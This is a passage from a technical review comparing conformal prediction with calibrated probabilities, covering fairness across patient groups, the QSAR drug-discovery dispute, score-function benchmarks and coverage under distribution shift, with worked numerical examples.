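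*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to five conformal methods and a fourth task, predicting people's income brackets, with race as the grouping. It replaced the human participants with language models, which are much cheaper. In the original three tasks, separate thresholds made the benefit less equal with the models, as they had with people, but the models poorly predicted the size of the change. For voices, the inequality rose from 1.11 to 1.79 with the language model and from 1.01 to 1.28 with people. For biographies, it rose only from 1.07 to 1.08 with the model.

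In all four tasks, benefits tended to be less equal under methods with more equal coverage and more equal under methods with more equal set sizes. Each trend is based on only five methods, and Cresswell is an author of both papers, so an independent replication would be valuable. Liu and colleagues favour a method that clusters similar labels and gives each cluster its own threshold, without using race, sex or age. In their tests, it balanced fairness and usefulness best.

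Bhattacharyya and colleagues use conformal sets to check whether a skin-lesion model is equally uncertain about patients of different sex, age and ethnicity. They used 23,254 images, mostly of white patients, and 12,209 images from a hospital in South Korea. They examine the model's sets and not doctors' decisions, so the study can't show whether unequal uncertainty leads to unequal care.

Subgroups in their data can also quickly end up with too few cases. The first collection has only 239 images of dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth. If the 1,488 calibration images have the same mix, about 15 of them show one. Splitting these by sex would leave seven or eight per group, but a separate threshold at 90 percent coverage needs at least nine.

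Equal coverage may still be the right standard when no person chooses from the list. If a clinic automatically sends every patient whose list includes melanoma for a biopsy, a group's coverage for melanoma is the share of its melanomas that the clinic catches.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

A hospital can check coverage within groups of patients, including the group who received a list of a given length. If lists with a single diagnosis are right equally often for young and old patients, doctors have some reason to trust them for both. Estimating a group's coverage to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 140 patients with confirmed diagnoses, and estimating it to within two points takes about 860. If the group makes up a tenth of all patients, the hospital has to follow roughly 1,400 or 8,600 people in all. However much data it collects, the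 impossibility theorem still holds, and no experiment can check coverage for one exact set of features if only one patient ever has them.

The fairness question needs a randomised trial with doctors and real cases, since Cresswell and colleagues tested online volunteers on everyday tasks. Each doctor would see ordinary conformal sets, sets with equal coverage across groups, sets with equal average size, calibrated probabilities, or no model output. The main result would be how much each kind of output changed diagnostic accuracy for each group of patients, compared with no output. The trial would need to recruit extra patients from the smaller groups, because the online trials had too few answers for those groups.

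## Studies that compare error rates, calibration and set size

A conformal classifier can abstain from predicting a single label, whereas an ordinary classifier always predicts one unless its user adds a rule for abstaining. Abstaining on doubtful cases usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate, so a comparison is fair only if both methods can abstain. Some experiments score the probabilities, some count how often the sets contain the true label, and some compare set sizes. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

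### Singletons and confident predictions

Suppose a clinic uses a model with two labels, "ill" and "healthy". Each label's conformal score is 1 − p, where p is its predicted probability, and the threshold is q. The prediction set then includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. Let m be the probability of the more likely label, so m ≥ 0.5. If q ≥ 0.5, the set always includes this label, and it includes the other, which has probability 1 − m, only if m ≤ q. The set therefore contains a single label exactly when m > q.

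With q = 0.8, a patient with a top probability of 0.85 gets one label and a patient at 0.75 gets both. A doctor who has only the probabilities can make the same call for every patient by naming the likelier label when its probability is above 0.8 and abstaining otherwise. If q is below 0.5, uncertain patients get an empty set instead of both labels, but a cut-off at 1 − q still reproduces the single-label sets. If the thresholds are class-conditional, the only change is that "ill" and "healthy" need different cut-offs.

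Conformal prediction adds a way to choose the cut-off so that at least 90 percent of the sets contain the true label. It doesn't make the model better at distinguishing patients with different labels.

Suppose the model classifies 850 of 1,000 patients correctly. Its top probability is above 0.8 for 600 of them, and it misclassifies 50 of these and 100 of the other 400. With q = 0.8, the conformal classifier gives a single label to those 600 patients, and about 92 percent of these labels are correct. The ordinary model's accuracy is 85 percent across all 1,000 patients, but it also rises to about 92 percent if the model abstains on the other 400.

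The example also shows why coverage is not the accuracy of the singletons. The sets cover 95 percent of patients, and a set with both labels can't miss, so all 50 misses are among the 600 singletons. Their error rate is 8.3 percent. In general, if a two-label problem produces no empty sets,

error rate among singletons = (1 − coverage) / share of singletons.

With 90 percent coverage and only 20 percent singletons, half of the singletons are wrong.

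Singletons can be equally unreliable in problems with more labels. Aleksandrova and Chertov (2021), in *Impact of Model-Agnostic Nonconformity Functions on Efficiency of Conformal Classifiers*, tested eight kinds of classifier on nine datasets with three to ten labels. Averaged over several error rates and scores, 98 percent of singletons were correct on an easy dataset of iris flowers, but only 50 percent were correct on one of wine ratings. Coverage was close to its target across the study as a whole.

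With three or more labels, a cut-off on the top probability no longer identifies which patients get single-label sets, because the second-highest probability also matters. If a label needs a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the set, a patient with probabilities of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 for labels A, B and C gets {A, B}, while one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 gets {A}. But anyone with the probabilities can still produce the same sets by listing every label at or above 0.30.

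### A dispute over 550 drug-discovery models

Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict from a compound's structure whether it will be active against a given protein, which helps them decide which compounds to make or test. *Large scale comparison of QSAR and conformal prediction methods and their applications* (Bosc, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and conformal versions of such models for 550 human proteins. The data came from ChEMBL, a public database, with a median of 391 compounds per protein.

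Both versions used random forests with the same settings. The ordinary forest trained on 80 percent of a protein's compounds. The conformal version needed some of these for calibration, so its forest trained on only 56 percent of the total. The conformal version also used separate thresholds for active and inactive compounds. Bosc and colleagues repeated the split 100 times and took the median result for each compound.

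Their main measure was the average of two accuracies, one for the active compounds and one for the inactive. The ordinary forests averaged 0.81, and 505 of the 550 reached 0.7, which the researchers considered good.

The conformal models were harder to score because they sometimes returned both labels or neither. Bosc and colleagues counted "both" as correct in one set of results and gave it no credit in another. They always counted empty sets as wrong. The table gives approximate averages. The last column and two figures in the earlier columns were calculated from the published averages.

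| Confidence level | Both labels | No label | Correct if "both" counts as right | Correct if "both" counts as wrong | Correct among single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 16% | 74% | 73% | 88% |
| 80% | 8% | 4% | 84% | 76% | 86% |
| 90% | 32% | 0.2% | 94% | 62% | 91% |

Bosc and colleagues concluded that the conformal models outperformed the ordinary ones for most proteins, but this conclusion depends on counting a prediction of "both" classes as right. Counted that way, all 550 conformal models were good at the 80 and 90 percent levels. If "both" counts as wrong, only 208 were good at the 90 percent level.

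Krstajic (2019) objected to this in *Missed opportunities in large scale comparison of QSAR and conformal prediction methods*, a letter to the journal. He asked how anyone could turn a "both" prediction into a correct classification in practice, and wanted to see error rates for the single-label predictions alone. He also complained that the study, despite its general title, had tested only one kind of model with fixed settings and had not examined how much the results varied with the choice of calibration compounds. In his view, the evidence was "not adequate to reach any conclusion whatsoever".

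In *Reply to "Missed opportunities in large scale comparison"* (2019), Bosc and colleagues answered that their title followed the field's conventions and that their methods section gave the details. They acknowledged using only one calibration split in each of the 100 rounds, but expected this to make very little difference. Krstajic later pointed out that they had not answered the objection about "both".

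Krstajic was right about "both" predictions. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so the fourth column of the table measures coverage, and a program that printed both labels for every compound would score 100 percent. The user chooses the coverage in advance, and conformal prediction guarantees it separately for active and inactive compounds. A conformal model at the 90 percent level should therefore meet a threshold of 0.7 no matter how poor its random forest is.

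Counting "both" as wrong is unfair in the other direction, because it treats an abstention as a mistake. The last column comes closest to what Krstajic asked for. Single-label predictions appear to have been right about 86 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary forests. This gap doesn't show an advantage for conformal prediction, because the ordinary forests had to label every compound. A fair comparison would use the ordinary forests' accuracy on the compounds they were surest about, with the same share left out.

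Bosc and colleagues argue reasonably that how to treat a "both" prediction depends on the job. A chemist choosing a few compounds for expensive experiments would want only those with the single label "active". In a cheap first screen, the chemist might also keep the "both" compounds and discard the rest. For hERG, a heart protein that drugs can block with dangerous effects, the conformal model at the 90 percent level gave both labels to 27 percent of compounds. A safety team may well prefer to test all of these rather than trust a guess.

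Abstaining also discards some correct predictions. When Bosc and colleagues tested the models on compounds from a later release of the database, the conformal models at the 80 percent level did not assign exactly one label to 1,607 compounds. The ordinary forests classified about 60 percent of these correctly.

### The same coverage with very different uses

Krstajic (2020), in *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings*, extended the criticism to other work in drug discovery. He gave four imaginary sets of results that all have 86 percent coverage:

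| Both labels | Single label, correct | Single label, wrong | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 50% | 36% | 10% | 4% |
| 15% | 71% | 2% | 12% |
| 0% | 86% | 14% | 0% |

The first model is useless, and the third is correct for 97 percent of the compounds to which it gives a single label. Krstajic proposed that researchers report the share of predictions with a single label whenever they apply the method to a test set. Readers seem to need at least that share and the error rate among those predictions.

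(Only the last row is possible for a single model with the score 1 − p and fixed thresholds. Such a model can produce sets with both labels or empty sets, but not a mixture, since both would go to the compounds in the middle of the probability range. The other rows need a different score or results pooled from several models.)

Krstajic also doubted that a forest's predicted probability can measure how different a compound is from the training compounds. This objection affects how chemists interpret an empty set, but not the coverage guarantee, which holds for any score. Bosc and colleagues took an empty set as a sign that the compound was too unlike the training compounds. According to *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024), a two-label problem gives an empty set if the error rate α is above the larger of the two p-values, and a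 set with both labels if α is below the smaller.

A compound with p-values of 0.25 and 0.15 for its two possible labels gets no label at the 70 percent confidence level, one at 80 percent and both at 90 percent. With this score, an empty set at a low confidence level usually means that the forest's trees disagreed, which can happen even when the compound resembles the training data.

Krstajic thought conformal prediction could be valuable if its single-label predictions were more accurate than a standard model's predictions on all cases. That test is too easy, because a standard model that abstains on its least certain cases would usually pass it too.

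In *Beyond Heuristics*, Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026) added a conformal step to more than 100 existing models of toxicity and other chemical properties, without retraining them. They report that coverage reached its target throughout, and that the share of prediction sets with a single label was strongly correlated with older measures of how far a chemist should trust a prediction. The coverage result is reassuring about the data and the code, but it already follows from the theorem if the compounds are exchangeable.

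### Estimating how often a model is wrong

A hospital or an insurer may want to estimate a model's error rate before the outcomes are known. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways of doing this on five image datasets. Four of them average 1 minus the model's confidence over the test images. They take that confidence from the raw softmax outputs or from probabilities produced by Platt scaling (in its temperature-scaling form), histogram binning or isotonic regression.

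The fifth method runs conformal prediction backwards. Normally the user picks an error rate and receives a set. Here the set is already known, since it contains just the model's top label, and the method looks for a matching error rate:

1. Compute an APS score for every calibration picture, in this case the total probability of the labels down to and including the true one.
2. For a new picture, compute the same score for the model's top label.
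3. Count the calibration scores that are at least as high, and divide by n + 1, where n is the number of calibration pictures.
4. Average the results over all test pictures.

Ghandwani and colleagues found that the conformal method generally did best on the three datasets with about 100 labels or fewer, while histogram binning did best on the two larger ones, ImageNet and Places365. Isotonic regression was often accurate but tended to underestimate the error rate, which is more dangerous for an insurer than overestimating it. It was also sensitive to the amount of calibration data. On Places365, it was half as accurate with 2,500 calibration pictures as with 7,500, while the accuracy of the conformal method and Platt scaling changed little.

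The conformal estimates were never too low, which the researchers counted as an advantage, but this follows from the formula and has little to do with the model. Under exchangeability, the true label's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so its fraction in step 3 would average about one-half. The top label's score is never higher than the true label's, so the top label's fraction is at least as large. The estimated error rate for single-label predictions must therefore average about 50 percent or more, even if the model never makes a mistake.

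This fits most of the results. On CIFAR-100, the neural networks' error rates were about 49 to 56 percent, so an estimate slightly above 50 percent was close. On ImageNet, the true error rates were between 23 and 31 percent, and the conformal estimates were inaccurate. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't fit, because the error rates there were only about 12 to 15 percent, yet the paper describes the method as substantially better than softmax. Perhaps the code differs from the published formula.

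The comparison leaves out a simpler way to estimate a model's average error rate, which is to count its mistakes on the calibration pictures. With 2,000 pictures and a true error rate near 50 percent, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.1 percentage points.

A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its individual probabilities are poorly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns its predictions a probability of 0.9 in half of the cases and 0.5 in the rest, and is right 70 percent of the time in each half. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, so the estimated error rate is exactly right, but its ECE is 0.2. Ghandwani and colleagues note that the ECE is always at least as large as the error in their average. Their results therefore don't conflict with the CalArena benchmark, in which smooth calibration methods clearly outperformed binning.

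### Calibrating 21 classifiers on tabular data

Manokhin and Grønhaug measured the quality of the probabilities themselves. They trained 21 classifiers on 30 yes-or-no tasks from TabArena, a curated collection of real tables from fields such as finance, healthcare and marketing. They split each task's data into five parts and tested on each part in turn. They then retrained the classifiers, holding out some data to fit one of five calibrators. The Venn–Abers calibrator they used merged its two probabilities into one.

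The table shows the average change from the uncalibrated classifier, and how often the calibrator helped. A dash marks a result that the paper gives only in a chart.

| Calibrator | Change in log loss | Log loss improved in | Change in Brier score | Brier score improved in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.17% | 63.2% of runs | −4.14% | 54.2% of runs |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.91% | 57.5% |
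| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% | small fall | – |
| Isotonic regression | slight rise | – | −3.74% | 52.5% |
| Pearsonify | marked rise | – | rise | – |

Pearsonify is a recent software package that puts conformal-style intervals around probabilities. It did badly as a calibrator.

Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score but not the average log loss, probably because it can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Log loss penalizes a single confident mistake far more than the Brier score does. Merged Venn–Abers probabilities avoid these extremes and also had fewer cases of severe deterioration than the other calibrators.

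The average gains look larger than what a typical user would see. Platt scaling reduced log loss by almost 10 percent on average but helped in only about half of the runs. A few large gains can outweigh many small losses. For example, if nine runs get 2 percent worse and one gets 60 percent better, the average improvement is 4.2 percent.

The choice of classifiers also affects the average. Three of the 21, including naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, tended to have a worse log loss than a baseline that gives every case the overall class frequencies, the same baseline that ranked first on the study's ECE-based index. Models this poor have a lot to gain from calibration, but the strongest models had little to gain. TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data, had the best average rank on log loss, followed by CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Both ranked ahead of their own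 calibrated versions, as did a third strong model, the Explainable Boosting Machine. However, TabPFN, another pretrained model, benefited from beta calibration.

Part of the damage may come from the experiment's design. The uncalibrated classifier trained on all the available data, while the calibrated one trained on only part of it. If CatBoost got worse, the cause could be the calibrator or the smaller training set. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that they can't separate the two. A third version, trained on the smaller set and left uncalibrated, would make that possible.

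They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. Platt scaling and beta calibration normally leave the order of cases unchanged, so any change in AUC should come mostly from the smaller training set. For both methods, AUC changed by less than one percentage point on average. The loss of training data therefore seems to have done little harm on average, although it could matter more for log loss or on the smallest datasets.

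A user with a limited dataset gets the two effects together anyway, and has to decide whether to set aside some of the data for calibration. For the strongest models in this benchmark, it was usually better not to. Shaker and Hüllermeier reached a similar conclusion about well-tuned random forests.

Calibration hardly affected which label the classifiers chose, and the largest average gain in accuracy was 0.008 percent. Calibrating with Venn–Abers more than doubled the average processing time for predictions.

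Manokhin and Grønhaug recommend beta calibration and Venn–Abers as starting points, to be checked on each problem. The difference between the two is small, and the study has no significance tests, so it doesn't establish which is better. They also say the Venn–Abers interval is guaranteed to contain the true probability, which overstates the theorem.

### Set sizes with different scores

In experiments on prediction sets, coverage should be roughly the same for every method. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, argues that departures from the target can only come from chance or a programming mistake, and that researchers need not use coverage to compare scores. This is true for exchangeable data, but reporting coverage is still an easy way to catch mistakes.

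Set size depends heavily on the error rate that the researcher picks, and a ranking of scores at 10 percent may not hold at 1 percent. Boman therefore averages over a range of error rates. If A is the model's accuracy and size(α) is the average set size at error rate α, the measure is

I₁ = 1/(1 − A) × ∫ size(α) dα, with α running from 0 to 1 − A.

The upper limit for α is the model's own error rate, since few users would want sets that are wrong more often than the model's top label. In practice, Boman starts at α = 0.001 and uses 50 values. The average set sizes are much larger than set sizes at 90 percent coverage because they cover very low error rates too.

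The benchmark covers four image models and three datasets, with 100 random divisions into calibration and test data. Besides APS and RAPS, the main results include these scores:

- Label distance compares the model's probabilities with a vector that gives the label a probability of 1.
- Margin distance measures how far the output is from the point where the label would become, or stop being, the top choice.
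- Mean distance compares the output with the average output for calibration cases that have the label.
- SAPS is a relative of RAPS that ignores every probability except the largest and otherwise uses only the label's rank.
- Fast Gradient estimates how far the network's internal features would have to move for it to predict the label with certainty.

The table shows I₁ for ResNet-50, an older network, and for a Vision Transformer (ViT) on ImageNet. Lower is better.

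| Score | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label distance | 1.14 | 5.57 | 8.46 | 8.93 |
| Margin distance | 1.11 | 5.35 | 8.12 | 9.54 |
| Mean distance | 1.08 | 2.78 | 8.53 | 6.88 |
| APS | 1.19 | 6.71 | 15.5 | 25.8 |
| RAPS | 1.35 | 4.92 | 9.92 | 11.4 |
| SAPS | 1.26 | 4.75 | 9.60 | 11.1 |
| Fast Gradient | 1.12 | 4.25 | 7.64 | 8.39 |

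Mean distance gave the smallest sets for every combination of model and dataset except the two ResNets on ImageNet, where Fast Gradient did. A bug in the first version of the paper had made Fast Gradient look much worse. APS gave the largest sets on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which is unsurprising because it is designed for even coverage rather than small sets. The benchmark doesn't measure how even the coverage was, so it can't show whether APS's larger sets brought any benefit.

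How a score is computed can matter more than which type of score it is. Mean distance has six versions, because it can compare probabilities, logits or internal features, using either straight-line distance or angle. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, I₁ ranged from 8.5 to 118.7 across these versions. Margin distance had an I₁ of 8.1 with logits and angle, but 166 with probabilities and straight-line distance.

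The figure is large because the probability form of the margin score, which is the top probability minus the label's own, gives unlikely labels nearly equal scores. If the top label has a probability of 0.95, one unlikely label might score 0.949 and another 0.94999. Once the threshold rises above 0.95, all 1,000 labels enter the set. Computing the margin from logits keeps the scores of unlikely labels further apart.

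For ResNet-50, Boman chose the best version of each score using its benchmark results, which favours scores with many versions, such as mean distance. RAPS and SAPS had only one, untuned setting of their penalties. The main results also leave out plain LAC. The safest conclusion is that users should try several scores on their own model and use separate data for choosing the score and for setting the threshold.

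The theorem that LAC gives the smallest average sets assumes that the true probabilities are known, so these results don't contradict it. When the softmax outputs are wrong, a score that uses the network's internal features can give smaller sets.

The best score also depends on what the user means by efficient. Aleksandrova and Chertov compared LAC with the margin score in its probability form. In most cases, LAC had the smaller average set and the margin score had more singletons. The difference disappears with only two labels, because the margin score is then 1 − 2p, which puts labels in the same order as LAC's score, 1 − p. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) gives a related theoretical result that, for most of the usual measures of efficiency, the true probabilities are the ideal basis for a score only if there are two labels.

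Aleksandrova and Chertov also tried combining the two scores. They ran LAC at the chosen error rate and the margin score at half of it, and used the margin score's set whenever it was a singleton and LAC's was not. The combination matched or beat LAC on both measures of efficiency, and its average error rates stayed on target. However, the combined set can miss the true class whenever either original set does, so with a target of 10 percent, the error rate is only guaranteed to be at most 15 percent.

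A small average set size can hide a problem with rare labels. Boman reduced some classes to a tenth of their usual frequency and used class-conditional thresholds at 90 percent coverage. This worked well on CIFAR-10 with one rare class, which made up 1.08 percent of cases and appeared in 1.2 to 1.6 percent of the sets.

On CIFAR-100, ten rare classes each made up about 0.1 percent of cases. A rare class appeared on average in 7 to 28 percent of the prediction sets, depending on the score function. With about ten calibration cases for a class, the 90 percent threshold is the highest of their scores, so one badly misjudged picture can add the class to thousands of sets. Even with the best score function, when a set included a given rare class, the picture belonged to that class at most about 1.5 percent of the time, on average.

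## Performance when new cases differ from the calibration data

Both methods assume that the calibration data are representative of new cases. If a clinic gets a new scanner, or a disease becomes more common, last year's patients may no longer resemble this year's. This is called distribution shift, and it can leave the probabilities miscalibrated and the prediction sets below their stated coverage.

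### What can change

Write p for the distribution of the calibration data and q for that of the new cases.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x). For example, a clinic might start to see older patients, while the risk for patients with the same features stays the same.

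A model that gives every patient their true probability stays calibrated under covariate shift, but one that is only calibrated on average may not. The earlier model gave everyone a 20 percent probability of disease C, when half of the patients had a risk of 5 percent and half a risk of 35 percent. If the high-risk group grows to 80 percent of patients, 29 percent of all patients have C, but the model still gives everyone a probability of 20 percent.

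Prediction sets can lose coverage even when the probabilities are exactly right. In the earlier hospital example, the calibrated model's sets covered 98 percent of the easy patients and 86 percent of the hard ones. If the share of hard patients rises from 50 to 90 percent, overall coverage drops from 92 to 87 percent.

Under label shift, the class frequencies differ between the calibration data (p) and the new cases (q), but the features within each class have the same distribution, so q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x | y) = p(x | y). *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes this as a reasonable assumption in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. For example, it would hold in a pandemic that made a disease more common without changing its symptoms.

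The link between a case's features and its correct label can also change, for example if a new variant of a disease produces different symptoms. Conformal prediction and calibrated probabilities both fail when this happens. Scans from undiagnosed patients may show nothing unusual, so the clinic needs new diagnoses to detect the change.

### A rise in prevalence from 10 to 30 percent

Suppose a model gives each patient one of three probabilities of being ill. The calibration data contain 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Later, 30 percent of patients are ill, but the disease presents the same way as before. The table gives the numbers per 1,000 patients.

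| Model's probability of illness | Ill and healthy, at 10% prevalence | Ill and healthy, at 30% prevalence | Share ill, at 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 64 and 36 | 192 and 28 | 0.87 |
| 0.12 | 27 and 198 | 81 and 154 | 0.34 |
| 0.013 | 9 and 666 | 27 and 518 | 0.05 |

The model was perfectly calibrated before the change. Its probabilities now imply 176 ill patients per 1,000, but the actual number is 300. The earlier clinic with a testing threshold of 0.25 treats a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. Before the change, it was right to leave the middle group untested. Doing so now misses 81 ill patients per 1,000, which is as bad as 243 false alarms, while testing the group would produce 154 false alarms.

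Bayes' rule corrects the probabilities without retraining the model. Let w(y) = q(y) / p(y) be the ratio of the new frequency of label y to the old one. Then

q(y | x) = w(y) × p(y | x) / Σ_k w(k) × p(k | x).

Here w is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for "ill" and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for "healthy". For a patient with a stated probability of 0.12, the corrected one is

3 × 0.12 / (3 × 0.12 + 0.78 × 0.88) = 0.34,

which matches the table.

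The clinic can estimate the new prevalence from undiagnosed patients. In the calibration data, 64 percent of the ill patients and 4 percent of the healthy ones had an output of 0.64. If 22 percent of the new patients get that output, the prevalence π must satisfy 0.64π + 0.04(1 − π) = 0.22, so π is 0.30. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a method of this kind called black box shift estimation.

Suppose the clinic uses conformal prediction at 90 percent coverage, with the score 1 − p. The threshold is 0.36, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.64 to enter the set. The top group gets {ill} and the other two get {healthy}. These sets cover 96 percent of healthy patients but only 64 percent of ill ones, so marginal coverage falls from 92.8 percent to 86.4 percent when prevalence rises. This drop of 6.4 percentage points equals the rise in prevalence (0.20) times the difference in coverage between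 the two classes (0.32).

Class-conditional thresholds prevent this loss. They give the middle group {ill, healthy} and leave the other lists unchanged. The lists then include the true label for 91 percent of ill patients and 96 percent of healthy ones. Since label shift changes neither figure, marginal coverage stays above 90 percent at any prevalence. However, 23.5 percent of the new patients get both labels. Doctors could also still misread the lists, because the share of patients with the list {healthy} who are ill rises from 1.3 to 5 percent.

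The other conformal remedy is to weight each calibration case by w(y) when computing the threshold, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do. In the example, this restores coverage but gives both labels to 45.5 percent of patients if the scores still use the old probabilities. Correcting the probabilities with Bayes' rule first reduces this to 23.5 percent, so the correction for calibrated probabilities also makes the prediction sets more useful.

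Podkopaev and Ramdas tested both approaches under label shift in 2021. In a simulation with three classes, the class shares changed from 10, 60 and 30 percent to 30, 20 and 50 percent. Ordinary conformal sets missed their target coverage, but weighted ones reached it. In a two-class simulation, one class went from 50 to 80 percent of cases. Binned probabilities became miscalibrated, and the same kind of weights restored nearly perfect calibration. On a dataset of wine ratings, conformal sets with estimated weights fell slightly short of their target coverage.

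These results suggest that neither approach is inherently more robust to label shift, since both fail until the class weights are applied. But the researchers created the shifts, so they knew which kind of correction to use. The tests can't show which approach does better when nobody knows what has changed.

The correction can also magnify existing calibration errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that the calibration error of binned probabilities after the correction is at most 2κ times the original error, plus a term for errors in the weights, where κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest. In the example, κ is 3.9, so the original error could become almost eight times as large.

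### Weighting by a likelihood ratio

Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced weighted conformal prediction in 2019 for covariate shift. The weight is now a ratio for the inputs, w(x) = q(x) / p(x), which is large for patients who are more common in the new setting. For a new patient with features x, calibration case i counts for

w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)).

The threshold is the smallest calibration score for which the cases scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If no score qualifies, the list contains every label. When the weights are equal, each case has weight 1/(n + 1), and the method reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

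In the hospital where the share of hard patients rises from 50 to 90 percent, each hard calibration patient gets a weight of 1.8 and each easy one a weight of 0.2. The lists {A} for easy patients and {A, B} for hard ones cover only 87 percent of the weighted cases, so the threshold rises until hard patients get {A, B, C}. This brings coverage back above 90 percent but increases the average list from 1.9 to 2.8 diagnoses.

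The guarantee assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels is unchanged, that the weights are correct, and that every kind of new patient could also have appeared in the calibration data. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σw)² / Σw². In this example, 1,000 calibration patients give an effective sample size of about 610.

In practice, the weights are hard to estimate well. For label shift, the clinic estimates one number per class, but for covariate shift it must estimate a ratio for every possible combination of features, which Podkopaev and Ramdas expect to be harder. *KMM-CP* (2026) tested several ways to estimate these ratios on datasets of chemical toxicity and activity. Unweighted sets consistently fell short of their target coverage, and the shortfall grew at higher targets. Weights from a classifier or from density estimates removed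 only part of the shortfall. The paper's own method, which chooses weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the new ones, came closer to the target, and a selective version of it came closest.

Another approach is to let the model label the new cases itself and calibrate on those labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) presents a version that sometimes randomises the labels when the classifier is uncertain. In tests on three standard image datasets, this version reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

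### Adjusting the error rate as outcomes arrive

If the clinic learns each patient's diagnosis soon after issuing the list, it can correct its error rate as it goes. Gibbs and Candès proposed this in 2021 under the name adaptive conformal inference. Patient t gets a set built at error rate α_t, and then

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t),

where α is the target, err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the next error rate by 0.009, which makes the sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits offset one miss.

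The guarantee requires no assumption about the data. If α_t drops below 0, the method lists every label and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the method lists nothing and must miss. So α_t always stays within γ of the range from 0 to 1, the adjustments nearly cancel out over time, and after T patients

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γ × T).

Starting from α_1 = 0.1, the share of misses after 10,000 patients is within one percentage point of 10 percent.

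This guarantee applies only to the long-run average. A similar guarantee exists for probabilities. Foster and Vohra proved in the 1990s that a forecaster who randomises can remain calibrated in the long run on any sequence of yes-or-no outcomes.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, shows how far coverage can fall when new cases differ from the calibration data. The study trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on later data. The target was 90 percent coverage, but average coverage on the later data ranged from 12.4 to 99.9 percent, and three tasks lost more than 70 percentage points. Every task had more than 35,000 calibration cases, so small samples can't explain the losses.

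Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage on the three worst tasks by 47.5 to 71.8 percentage points. But on one of them, which had 459 possible labels, the prediction sets grew to between 74 and 89 percent of all the labels, and a set of 340 or more labels is of little use.

Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, but their results had almost no relation to how much coverage each task lost. The share of a model's feature importance that came from its top feature was a better warning sign. Two of the worst models relied mainly on a sales document number, and hardly any of the document numbers in the training data appeared again later. Across 16 tasks in nine fields, the top feature's share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. The relationship was much weaker for random forests and neural networks than for the boosted decision trees in the main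 study.

### Recalibration on recent cases

The most direct remedy is to collect new labelled cases and recalibrate. This works for both temperature scaling and conformal thresholds and does not require knowing what kind of shift occurred, but it assumes that future cases will resemble the new ones.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* describes networks trained to detect tumours in tissue images from three clinics. Conformal coverage met its target on new images from the same clinics but not on images from two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from those two clinics restored coverage.

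*Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction* (Morger, Svensson and colleagues, 2021) compared recalibration with retraining. It used Tox21, which contains the results of up to 12 toxicity tests on each of about 10,000 chemicals and was released in three batches. The models used separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic chemicals and allowed an error rate of 20 percent. The table gives averages over the 12 tests.

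| Training and calibration | Tested on | Error rate | Single-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | First batch, held-out compounds | 17% | 77% |
| First batch | Third batch | 31% | 72% |
| First and second batches together | Third batch | 23% | 71% |
| Trained on the first batch, calibrated on the second | Third batch | 21% | 51% |
| Trained on the first batch, calibrated on half of the third | Other half of the third batch | 18% | 50% |

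Replacing the calibration data brought the error rate close to its target, but it did not make the model better at classifying the new compounds. About half of them then got both labels or neither.

Class-conditional thresholds protect against label shift, so the rise in the error rate to 31 percent suggests that the compounds within each class had changed too. Part of the excess came from how Morger and colleagues combined 20 conformal predictors. They averaged the p-values, a procedure without a full guarantee, and a variant with a full guarantee lowered the error rate to 27 percent.

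Small numbers also affected the results. For one of the 12 tests, the second batch had only three toxic compounds, but a finite threshold at an error rate of 20 percent requires at least four. The study didn't test calibrated probabilities, so it doesn't show whether they would have performed better on the third batch.

Retraining on new data can improve the model as well as its calibration, but it doesn't always help. Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 points in one of Lee's three worst tasks and by 16 in another, but only from 0 to 2 percent in the third. Each figure comes from a single run.

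### Sepsis patients in other hospitals

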